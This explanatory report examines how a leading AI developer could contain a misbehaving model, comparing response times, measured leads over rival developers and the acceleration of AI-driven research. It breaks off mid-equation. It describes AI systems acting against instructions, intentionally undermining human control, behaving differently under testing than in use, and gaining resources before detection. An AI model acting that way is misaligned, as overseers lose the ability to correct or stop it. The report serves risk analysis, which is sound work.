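# Containing a misbehaving advanced AI: first-mover leads, shutdown and competition between developers

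## What a lead is, what containment is, and how the two are connected

Containing an advanced AI means limiting what it can reach or do once it misbehaves. Containment is affected by competition between developers, particularly when the leading developer discovers that its newest AI is acting against instructions and a rival is some months away from building an equally capable one. The leading developer has to find out whether it can still stop the system. It also has to decide how long it can keep the system switched off without losing its lead, since the rival will keep working.

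The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has written detailed scenarios of this situation. *AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind it. In one ending, OpenBrain learns that its most capable model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and shuts the model down. The group's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong rivals only one month behind, because several real companies seemed to be competing closely for first place at the start of 2026.

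In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), the journalist Madison Mills reports that more than two dozen sources described human control as falling dangerously far behind the power of the technology.

### The basic terms

A model is the part of an AI system that training produces. During training, computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs its tasks well. The weights are stored in a file. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model on suitable hardware, and with enough hardware can run many copies at once. The hardware and the running time on it are usually called compute.

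Some developers publish their weights, and nobody can recall these open-weight models once other people have downloaded them. Other developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model. A developer may also use a model internally for some time before releasing it, or never release it, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell who is ahead. Weights matter for containment because a model is not tied to one machine. Turning off a server stops the copies running there but does not affect copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

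The first mover is the first project to build an AI at a given level of capability, and a follower is a project that reaches that level later. The lead is the calendar time between the first mover reaching that level and the next project reaching it. Nobody can measure a lead until the follower arrives, so any figure for a current lead is an estimate of how long the follower will take. That estimate will be wrong if the follower speeds up, copies the first mover's methods or obtains its weights.

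Loss of control has several competing definitions. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the one in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers cases where nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, requires less. Its definition covers cases where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and this leads to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

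*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tries to put this variety in order by dividing loss of control into three degrees. Apollo's researchers reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios and compared them by severity and by how hard it would be to interrupt the harm once it had begun. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below the threshold that US agencies use for events of national importance. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control ends in human extinction.

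The developer in the opening case has so far suffered a deviation at most, since it still holds the servers. It fears moving from there to the bounded degree, where containment is still possible but may be very expensive. This scheme has no obvious place for an AI that nobody can ever remove but that leaves humanity alive. Gruetzemacher's scheme includes that outcome among its "impossible" cases, which he notes need not end in extinction. He also separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, from accidental loss of control, such as when many AI systems interact too quickly for people to oversee them. The opening case is adversarial, which matters because an adversary adapts to whatever people do against it.

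In this report, containment includes both isolation and shutdown. Isolation keeps an AI cut off from the internet and other outside systems before anything goes wrong. Shutdown stops an AI that is already acting outside its operators' control. Gruetzemacher uses "containment" more narrowly, to mean stopping an incident that is under way, which is close to what this report calls shutdown.

### Two comparisons of time

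Containment works only if people can respond before the AI reaches a position from which nobody could remove it. To respond, they have to notice the problem, decide what to do, and carry it out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company needs three days to notice that its AI is misbehaving, two days to confirm the finding and choose a response, and one day to shut down every copy. The response takes six days in total, which leaves four days to spare if the AI needs ten to reach that position. If the AI needs only four days, it gets there while the company is still deciding what to do. A faster off-switch would not help then, because noticing and deciding alone take five days.

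Real organisations would find each part harder than the example suggests. Somani and colleagues point out that detection depends on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers themselves, with little outside checking, and that a model may behave differently in a test than in use. They found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so that decision would have to be improvised. They also warn that containment measures may not work if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

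Carrying out the decision can also take more than one step. In Gruetzemacher's account, responders first halt the incident and then remove the threat. They can safely relax their measures only after doing both, and if they relax them too early, they have to start again.

The time the AI needs is more uncertain than the time people need to respond. Gruetzemacher allows that some kinds of loss of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. At that ratio, one minute for the masters is almost two years for the prisoner. The ratio is Vinge's supposition, not a measurement of any existing system, but it shows that whether a one-day response is fast enough depends on what the AI can do in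 a day. Developers can lengthen the time the AI needs by isolating it, and shorten the time people need by improving monitoring or agreeing in advance who may order a shutdown.

The second comparison applies after a successful shutdown, when the leader pauses to find and repair the fault. If the pause lasts longer than its lead, a follower reaches the same level of capability. If that follower has built its AI in a similar way, its AI poses the same danger, and the leader's pause no longer protects anyone.

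Time lost in the first comparison also counts in the second. A company with a six-month lead that needs two months to discover the fault has four months left for the decision, the shutdown and the repair. A two-week investigation uses up about a sixth of the lead in the scenario above where OpenBrain's nearest rival is three months behind, and about half in the scenario where rivals are one month behind.

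This second limit is less fixed than the first, because the follower might stop as well, out of alarm or because a government orders it to. The leader might also tell its rivals what it has found, or the follower's AI might turn out not to have the fault. The lead is therefore the time available if nobody else changes their plans.

The length of a developer's lead also affects how soon it acts to contain an AI. A developer with a short lead has a reason to keep a suspect AI running while it investigates, which gives the AI more time to act. A developer with a long lead can pause in response to a weak warning sign, because a false alarm would use up only a small part of that lead.

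### Who or what is ahead

Writers on this subject use "first mover" for both a project that controls its AI and an AI that controls itself. The two call for different responses. A project that controls its AI is a human organisation with staff, premises and laws to obey. Its leaders can use the lead to make the AI safer, earn money or gain power, and rivals and governments can bargain with them or pressure them.

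When the AI controls itself, the developer becomes one of the parties trying to contain it. A long lead gives a project that is still in control time for repairs. But if the AI is out of control, a long lead means a long period in which people have no AI of comparable ability to use against it. The opening case falls between these two, because the AI has stopped following instructions but the company still controls the machines it runs on.

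Great capability alone does not produce a single first mover of either kind. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of one chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace notes that the people who build an AI may not be the people who decide what it does. For example, a company might sell adapted versions of its AI to many organisations. Grace writes that the AI would in a sense have taken over the world, but its many copies would be acting for much of society, with no common plan.

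### Lead and capability gap

The lead is a length of time, and the capability gap is how much more able the leader's AI is than the follower's at one moment. The same lead can go with a small gap or a large one, depending on how fast AI improves. Suppose that in both projects, ability (measured, say, as the amount of research an AI can do in a day) doubles every d months. A lead of L months then makes the leader's AI 2^(L/d) times as able as the follower's. With a three-month lead, the leader's AI is about 19% more able if ability doubles every twelve months (2^(3/12) ≈ 1.19), and eight times as able if ability doubles every month (2^3 = 8).

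If the leader stops, however, the follower catches up after three months in both cases. How long a developer can pause depends on the lead, not the size of the gap. The gap affects what the leader's AI could do to everyone else in the meantime and whether a follower's AI could help stop it. How far AI that does AI research could shorten the doubling time is a separate, long-standing question.

### Where the question came from

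The mathematician I. J. Good opened his 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, with rapid progress once AI does the research that improves AI. He added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge thought in 1993 that nobody could count on this. He thought that confining a superhuman machine was impractical, and that rules strict enough to restrain one would also make it less able than unrestrained versions, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. He also didn't think governments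 could simply forbid the technology, since that "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

In a long series of blog posts in late 2008, collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how far ahead the first project would be. Yudkowsky expected one project's AI to improve itself until it was far more capable than anything else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes him speaking of weeks or hours, though he also wrote that his core argument would still hold if the rise took two years. Hanson expected many firms to share progress through trade and copying, as in the farming and industrial revolutions. He gave Yudkowsky's scenario a small chance, which he thought was enough to justify some people working on it. He also listed factors that affect the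 size of a winner's lead. For example, the lead widens when earlier wins help a firm win again, and narrows when information leaks. In 2011 the two held a live debate on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger part of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the vocabulary still in use. Bostrom asked whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which Grace summarizes as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. For evidence, he looked at earlier technological races, where leading projects had been a few months to a few years ahead. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* describes the opposing view, still a common reply to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that growth will be continuous and spread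 over many projects, with others always close behind the front-runner.

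## How long leads last today and what closes them

Researchers measure today's leads by taking the follower's best public score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, on a given day. They then find the first day on which the leader's best public score was at least that high. The lag is the time between the two days.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) applied this method to an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on December 3, so its lag had grown by 29 days to 93. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days before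 December 3.

The lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better, and then it drops. A lag measured on the day of that release is therefore at its shortest, and an average over several months will usually be longer.

Several other groups publish estimates of the lag. The research group Epoch AI scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. It uses the index to compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights are not released, and, in a separate analysis, Chinese models with American ones. A third comparison, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, covers only cybersecurity skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested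 one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, used about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks.

| Comparison | Date or period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average (8 index points) | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and US models, general ability | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
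| DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five fields | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight and closed models, public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months | *how far behind are open models* |
| Open-weight and closed models, private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months | *how far behind are open models* |
| Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
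| Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general ability | December 3, 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo and closed models, general ability | December 3, 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

By contrast, Stanford University's *AI Index 2026*, an annual survey of the field, concludes that the gap between US and Chinese models has effectively closed. But a small difference in scores can still take a long time to make up. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, and its GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months later, scores 158, only about 5% higher.

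### Why the measures disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how strictly researchers define catching up. To get its figure of four months, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and used a generous rule, counting the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. The eight-point gap fits the stricter figure better, since the leading score on the index has been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points take nearly seven months.

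The choice of tests can matter even more. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, according to its developer's results, but CAISI put the lag at eight months. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them used private tasks. The model did well on familiar tests, scoring 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5. But on a private test of translating software tools into another programming language, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

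CAISI combined such results using a statistical model from educational testing. Each AI model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Fitting this to all the results gives each AI model one ability score. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where 200 points mean a threefold difference in the odds of success. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. The gap in the percentage of tasks solved is much smaller on a test where both models get nearly everything right.

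The LessWrong analysis found the same pattern across many models, with lags almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. The likely reason is that developers of open-weight models train towards the public tests or fail to filter the test questions out of their training data. *how far behind are open models* also gives two reasons why the private figure might be too high. Private testers often rent Chinese models from outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives the closed side more chances of a lucky early result. But the analysis suggests that the lag on real work is probably longer still, because large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

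In cybersecurity, the same model can appear ahead or behind depending on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, above the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) helps explain the difference. Its appendix describes CyberGym as essentially saturated, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. Some estimates also rest on few tasks. CAISI's preliminary cybersecurity score for another Chinese model, Kimi K3, had a wide margin of error because it came from 41 tasks in one benchmark.

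AISI's own tests gave two different results for Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, it matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated network, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. That result may still be more relevant to loss of control, where an AI would have to act on its own for a long time.

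It is also unclear whether the lag is growing. The LessWrong analysis found that it was shortest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. Epoch's average for open-weight models rose from three months in the period up to October 2025 to four in early 2026. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity had shrunk from the six to ten months it had been through most of 2025, but warned that open-weight developers might not repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap moves in cycles, in which a leading developer jumps ahead with a new method and the others then work out what it did and copy it. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models took half as long in each new era to match the era's first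 closed model. The lag can still grow while this happens, because the leading developers may have moved well past that first model by the time an open one matches it.

All of these figures measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. A developer considering a pause needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which nobody can observe yet. The published figures underestimate that time if the lag is growing and overestimate it if a follower is about to release a much better model.

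### Leads between the top developers

Most published estimates of the lag compare the best closed models with open-weight or Chinese ones. But the leader's nearest follower is usually another American developer of closed models, and two cases from 2026 suggest that leads among the top developers are much shorter than those estimates.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, through a security programme called Project Glasswing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had succeeded at that level before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and, by AISI's estimate, would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack,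 succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, sixteen days after the announcement. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 also finished the network in 3 of 10 attempts. By then AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second network, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. The difference between three and six successes is weak evidence that the newer version was ahead, because two equally able models with ten attempts each and nine successes between them would differ by three or more over a third of the time. Its completion of the second network is better evidence.

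Epoch AI later combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and reached a similar conclusion. An early version of Mythos Preview had been very close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the long-term trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the difference of perhaps four months between the models is uncertain. Epoch also found that many of the tests first used to compare them were nearly saturated and could not have shown a large difference. AISI had the same problem with its short tasks, because both models succeeded almost every time on the longest of them.

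OpenAI had therefore matched a version of Mythos Preview that had impressed testers only weeks before, but it had not clearly matched the version Anthropic's partners were using.

The second case involves general ability. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Epoch AI's November 11 newsletter reported that the model scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, five points equal a little over four months of progress. But Epoch reported on November 17, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2.

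A jump of four months' progress thus produced a public lead of about a week. Four months is how long the leading score would normally take to rise by that amount, but a rival that already has a better model close to release can reach the same score much sooner. The same caution applies to the seven months by which Mythos Preview beat the trend. The AI Futures Project's scenarios put OpenBrain's rivals between one and nine months behind, and the one-month version looks closer to these two cases.

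### What closes a lead

GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview by sixteen days, too soon for OpenAI to have built it in response. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on how smaller developers compete, assumes that a new training run alone takes about three months. Both companies must have been developing similar abilities at the same time, and the same is true of the two November models.

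AI developers have independently made the same discovery before. In *How useful is the information you get*, an article on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders cite the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe the best model size and amount of training data for a given amount of compute. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew these laws before Google's DeepMind published them. OpenAI also kept quiet about training models to reason at length before answering. Buck had heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew this method. A leading developer may therefore overestimate or underestimate its lead.

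Independent discovery is less helpful to firms with little compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai), combined. Epoch AI asks whether such firms can make up the difference by using their compute more efficiently. To do so, they need methods that help them more than they help the leader, because an idea that helps both equally leaves the gap unchanged.

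Firms with less compute probably innovate more slowly than the leaders, if anything, according to Epoch's essay. Testing ideas takes compute, and AI developers spend most of theirs on experiments. Some inventions, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, also help more at a larger scale. The essay notes that OpenAI and Google made most of the major advances. Still, a shortage of compute pushes small firms to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, and DeepSeek has produced several well-known improvements to training.

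Copying published work takes less work than inventing it. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, working from a general description before DeepMind published the details. The team's system scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough to start others working on it. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and several other developers followed within months. Epoch's essay repeats a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to reproduce the method.

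Even a firm that understands a new method on the day of its release has to train a model with it, and the leader keeps working in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying has not let them skip most of the research. Leaders can copy too, and open-weight developers make this easy by publishing so much.

Researchers who change jobs take what they know with them, including which ideas failed. But they move to leading developers as well as away from them, and the richest firms can pay the most. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff movement probably does more to narrow the gaps between the large American developers than to help a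 poorer firm catch up, because those developers hire from the same group of people.

Information also spreads through conversation. Buck, who works outside the companies but knows many of their staff, writes that he often hears about one company from friends at another. He guesses that an insider's private information is about as valuable as knowing now everything he will know in 2.5 months. Company employees he asked gave similar answers. The estimate covers information useful for AI safety, not how far one company's models are ahead of another's, but it suggests that few important secrets last long.

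Distillation is the channel that most favours the follower. The follower sends the leader's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges. At around 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per exchange, that is about 100 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil its R1 model into smaller ones.

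Distilling R1 preserved most of its ability in a mid-sized model but much less in a small one. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a mathematics competition and correctly answered 71.5% of a set of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored 72.6% and 62.1% on the same tests, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9% and 33.8%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation might let a follower achieve broad ability with several times less compute, and strong performance in a narrow field with far less than that. This does not close the whole gap. If distillation cuts the compute needed to a third, for example, a firm with a tenth of the leader's compute still has only about a third of what it needs to match the leader.

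Distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. Distillation also doesn't replace the long process of trial and error by which models learn to reason in many different settings, so followers still have to pay for that training themselves.

Distillation also makes measured lags harder to interpret. As Buck and Anders point out, a follower that depends on it may be further behind in its own methods than its scores suggest. If a follower has stayed three months behind by training on the leader's outputs and the leader pauses, those outputs stop improving, and the follower could need much more than three months to reach the leader's level. The follower also loses access to the leader's best outputs if the leader withholds its best model from the public. Neither limit applies to a rival that develops its own methods.

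Theft of weights could end a lead much faster than any of these, because the thief would have the leader's model itself. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the weights of one of OpenBrain's models. The thief would not automatically be able to build the next model, so the leader could pull ahead again, but the stolen model could help with the thief's research. If the leader discovered that its AI was misaligned and shut down every copy it had, the stolen copy would have the same fault and would keep running. Public benchmark scores would not reveal the theft, since a thief has good reason not to submit a stolen model for testing.

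The remaining way to catch up is to get more compute, which Epoch's essay treats as the biggest factor in who can compete for first place. The essay offers a weak guess that the overall compute gap between Chinese and American developers has changed little so far, and that this is why the lag in ability has changed little too. American companies are now building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars, while export controls limit Chinese firms' access to the best chips and China's own chip production is behind. The essay therefore considers the gap between the two countries unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. Chinese developers could still smuggle chips or rent computing power abroad, and over a longer period China's chip industry could catch up.

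Epoch AI concludes that firms with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the front, though a major new method could change that. The measured lags show that they can still follow some months behind. That is enough to make containment harder, because a firm that never takes first place can still reach a dangerous level of capability soon after the leader does, and may then publish the weights.

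### What public scores miss

The table measures every lag from the date a model became available to the public or to testers, but the developer had the model before then. For models at the same level, the true lead is the public lag plus the time the leader held its model before release, minus the time the follower held its own. If two companies release equally good models a week apart, but the leader had held its model for three months and the follower for one, the true lead was two months and a week. If both held their models for equally long, the public lag equals the true lead.

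Buck and Anders list some past delays before companies made their advances public. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model. It had an early form of o1's reasoning method by November 2023, ten months before it released o1. More recently, Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview about a month after it began using the model internally. Writing in 2026, Buck and Anders thought that competition had shortened these delays and that a company could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months.

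For reasoning models, the measured lead can depend heavily on the starting date. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out in January 2025. Counted from November 2023, the lag would be about fourteen months. That is probably too high, because OpenAI's early version would have been weaker than the model it released, and DeepSeek must also have had R1 for some time before publishing it. But the true lead could well have been several months longer than the public one.

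Developers may now be holding models back for other reasons. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. One of these, a version of Claude kept for research, helped a mathematician at Anthropic prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. According to Mills's sources, both companies have had trouble making these models safe enough to release.

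Mills doesn't give a lead in months, and estimating one from achievements of this kind would be guesswork. Great strength in mathematics doesn't show how far ahead a model is in cybersecurity or AI research. She also describes both companies as having such models, so the size of any lead between them is unclear. The gap between these two developers and everyone who depends on public models is more likely to have grown. Epoch AI similarly notes that its figure for open-weight models may understate the true gap, because closed developers don't always release their best models.

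A developer deciding whether to pause needs to know about its rival's internal model, but can usually learn about it only through rumours, former employees or the rival's own statements. Buck and Anders expect such information to become harder to get if one company's AI speeds up its research. A company confident of being well ahead would have less reason to release its models, so outsiders would see less of its progress just as its lead was growing.

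## How AI that does AI research could widen a lead

If AI improves at an accelerating pace, a follower can stay the same number of months behind the leader while its AI falls further behind in ability. The main reason to expect this acceleration is that AI now does part of the research that improves AI.

### From months to ratios

The capability gap that a lead produces depends on the doubling time, by the formula 2^(L/d) given earlier. The best-known measure with an estimated doubling time is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

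METR at first estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of its later data, puts the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. METR gave the same doubling time in November 2026. A six-month lead therefore meant a time horizon about 1.8 times as long at the old pace, and means one about 3.2 times as long at the new pace. If the doubling time halved again, to 1.8 months, the same lead would mean a time horizon about 10 times as long. Time horizons measure task length, so a model with three times the time horizon isn't necessarily three times as useful or as dangerous.

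If capability doubles at fixed intervals, a developer with a constant lead in time stays ahead by the same ratio. That ratio grows only if growth speeds up. The simplest formula for such acceleration sets capability equal to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is a fixed future date. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, for example six months, then three, then one and a half. The formula gives infinite capability at T, so it must break down before then, but it shows how acceleration widens the gap in capability even when the lead in time stays constant.

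A follower L months behind has a capability of 1/(T − t + L), so the leader is ahead by a factor of 1 + L/(T − t). If the lead is six months, the follower has two-thirds of the leader's capability a year before T, a third three months before T, and a seventh one month before T.

The lead can also grow if the leader speeds up and the follower does not, which could happen if the leader alone had AI good enough to do research. If the leader made as much progress in one month as the follower made in two, the lead would grow by a month every month. A six-month lead would grow to eighteen months in a year.

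### Whether the feedback is strong enough

AI progress accelerates by itself only if better AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding improvements slows it down. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a case in which AI does all AI research and the amount of hardware stays fixed, so all progress has to come from software, which includes training methods, data and model design.

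Economists have a standard formula for problems of this kind. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI gets out of a given amount of hardware, and let R be the amount of research effort. The growth rate of software is then proportional to

R^λ · S^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. While people do the research, research effort R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, R grows in proportion to the software level S, because better software lets the same hardware do more research. Substituting S for R makes the growth rate of S proportional to S^(λ − β), so growth accelerates if λ/β is greater than 1, stays exponential if it is exactly 1, and slows down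 if it is less than 1.

Forethought uses this ratio directly and calls it r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. The formula 1/(T − t) is one of many possible accelerating paths. For example, with λ = 1 and r = 2, software grows in proportion to 1/(T − t)², and a six-month lead amounts to a ninefold advantage in software when the leader is three months from T.

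An example from the report shows how the two outcomes come about. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling requires three times as many papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. The doubling after that requires 18 papers and takes four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if each doubling requires only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, the third takes about five weeks, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

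A follower might automate its research three months after the leader, with the same hardware and from the same starting level. In the fizzling case, once both have automated, the leader's software is never more than twice as good as the follower's, and the two are level for longer and longer periods. In the accelerating case, the leader completes its fifth doubling after about six months, when the follower has completed only one. The leader's software is then 16 times as good, although its lead is still three months.

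Forethought estimated r by comparing how fast software had improved with how fast research effort had grown. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. Most of these figures include only efficiency gains, so Forethought raised its estimate to allow for new abilities and for improvements made after the main stage of training. Its best guess was 1 to 4.

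The report also calculates how fast software would improve at different values of r if the first doubling after full automation took a month. With r at 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With r at 0.7, they would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. The report roughly equates that with the current yearly improvement in the best AI systems from software and hardware together. A lead of a few months could therefore matter a great deal for a year or so, even if progress eventually tapered off.

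### The limit set by compute

These historical estimates may overstate how much researchers contributed, because the compute available for their experiments was also growing. A million AI systems doing research on a fixed set of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Growing compute also let people find easy improvements that work only at larger scales, and fixed hardware would end that source of progress. Forethought partly accepts this objection and lowers its best guess for r to between about 0.5 and 2, which leaves open whether growth would accelerate.

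Several things could loosen the limit. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could choose their experiments better, catch mistakes before running them and stop them once the result was clear.

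Training time is another possible limit, since the main stage of training for a leading model can take several months. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, they could cut the training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for making the model larger. Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. It considers an explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and people don't step in, but isn't confident either way.

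If the compute objection is right and experiments are the scarce resource, AI researchers would be most useful to the company with the most chips. Two developers with similar amounts of compute might then stay close, while a follower with less compute might fall behind even if its AI researchers were equally good.

### From a better AI to a richer economy

A leader can also pull ahead by earning more from its AI and investing the money. In the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models two competing economies over 20 years to find out when a temporary lead starts to widen by itself. The title refers to a situation in which the gaps keep growing and the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. The phrase resembles Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", but Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would bring military dominance.

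His model tracks the gap between leader and follower in the quality of their AI, in how widely their economies use it, and in their hardware capacity. Some versions add a gap in other capital. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means that the two are level. If hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the outcome depends on only two gaps, x for technology and z for use. After the initial head start has faded, they change as follows (with simpler letters than Sytsma's):

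dx/dt = a·x + b·z

dz/dt = c·x + d·z

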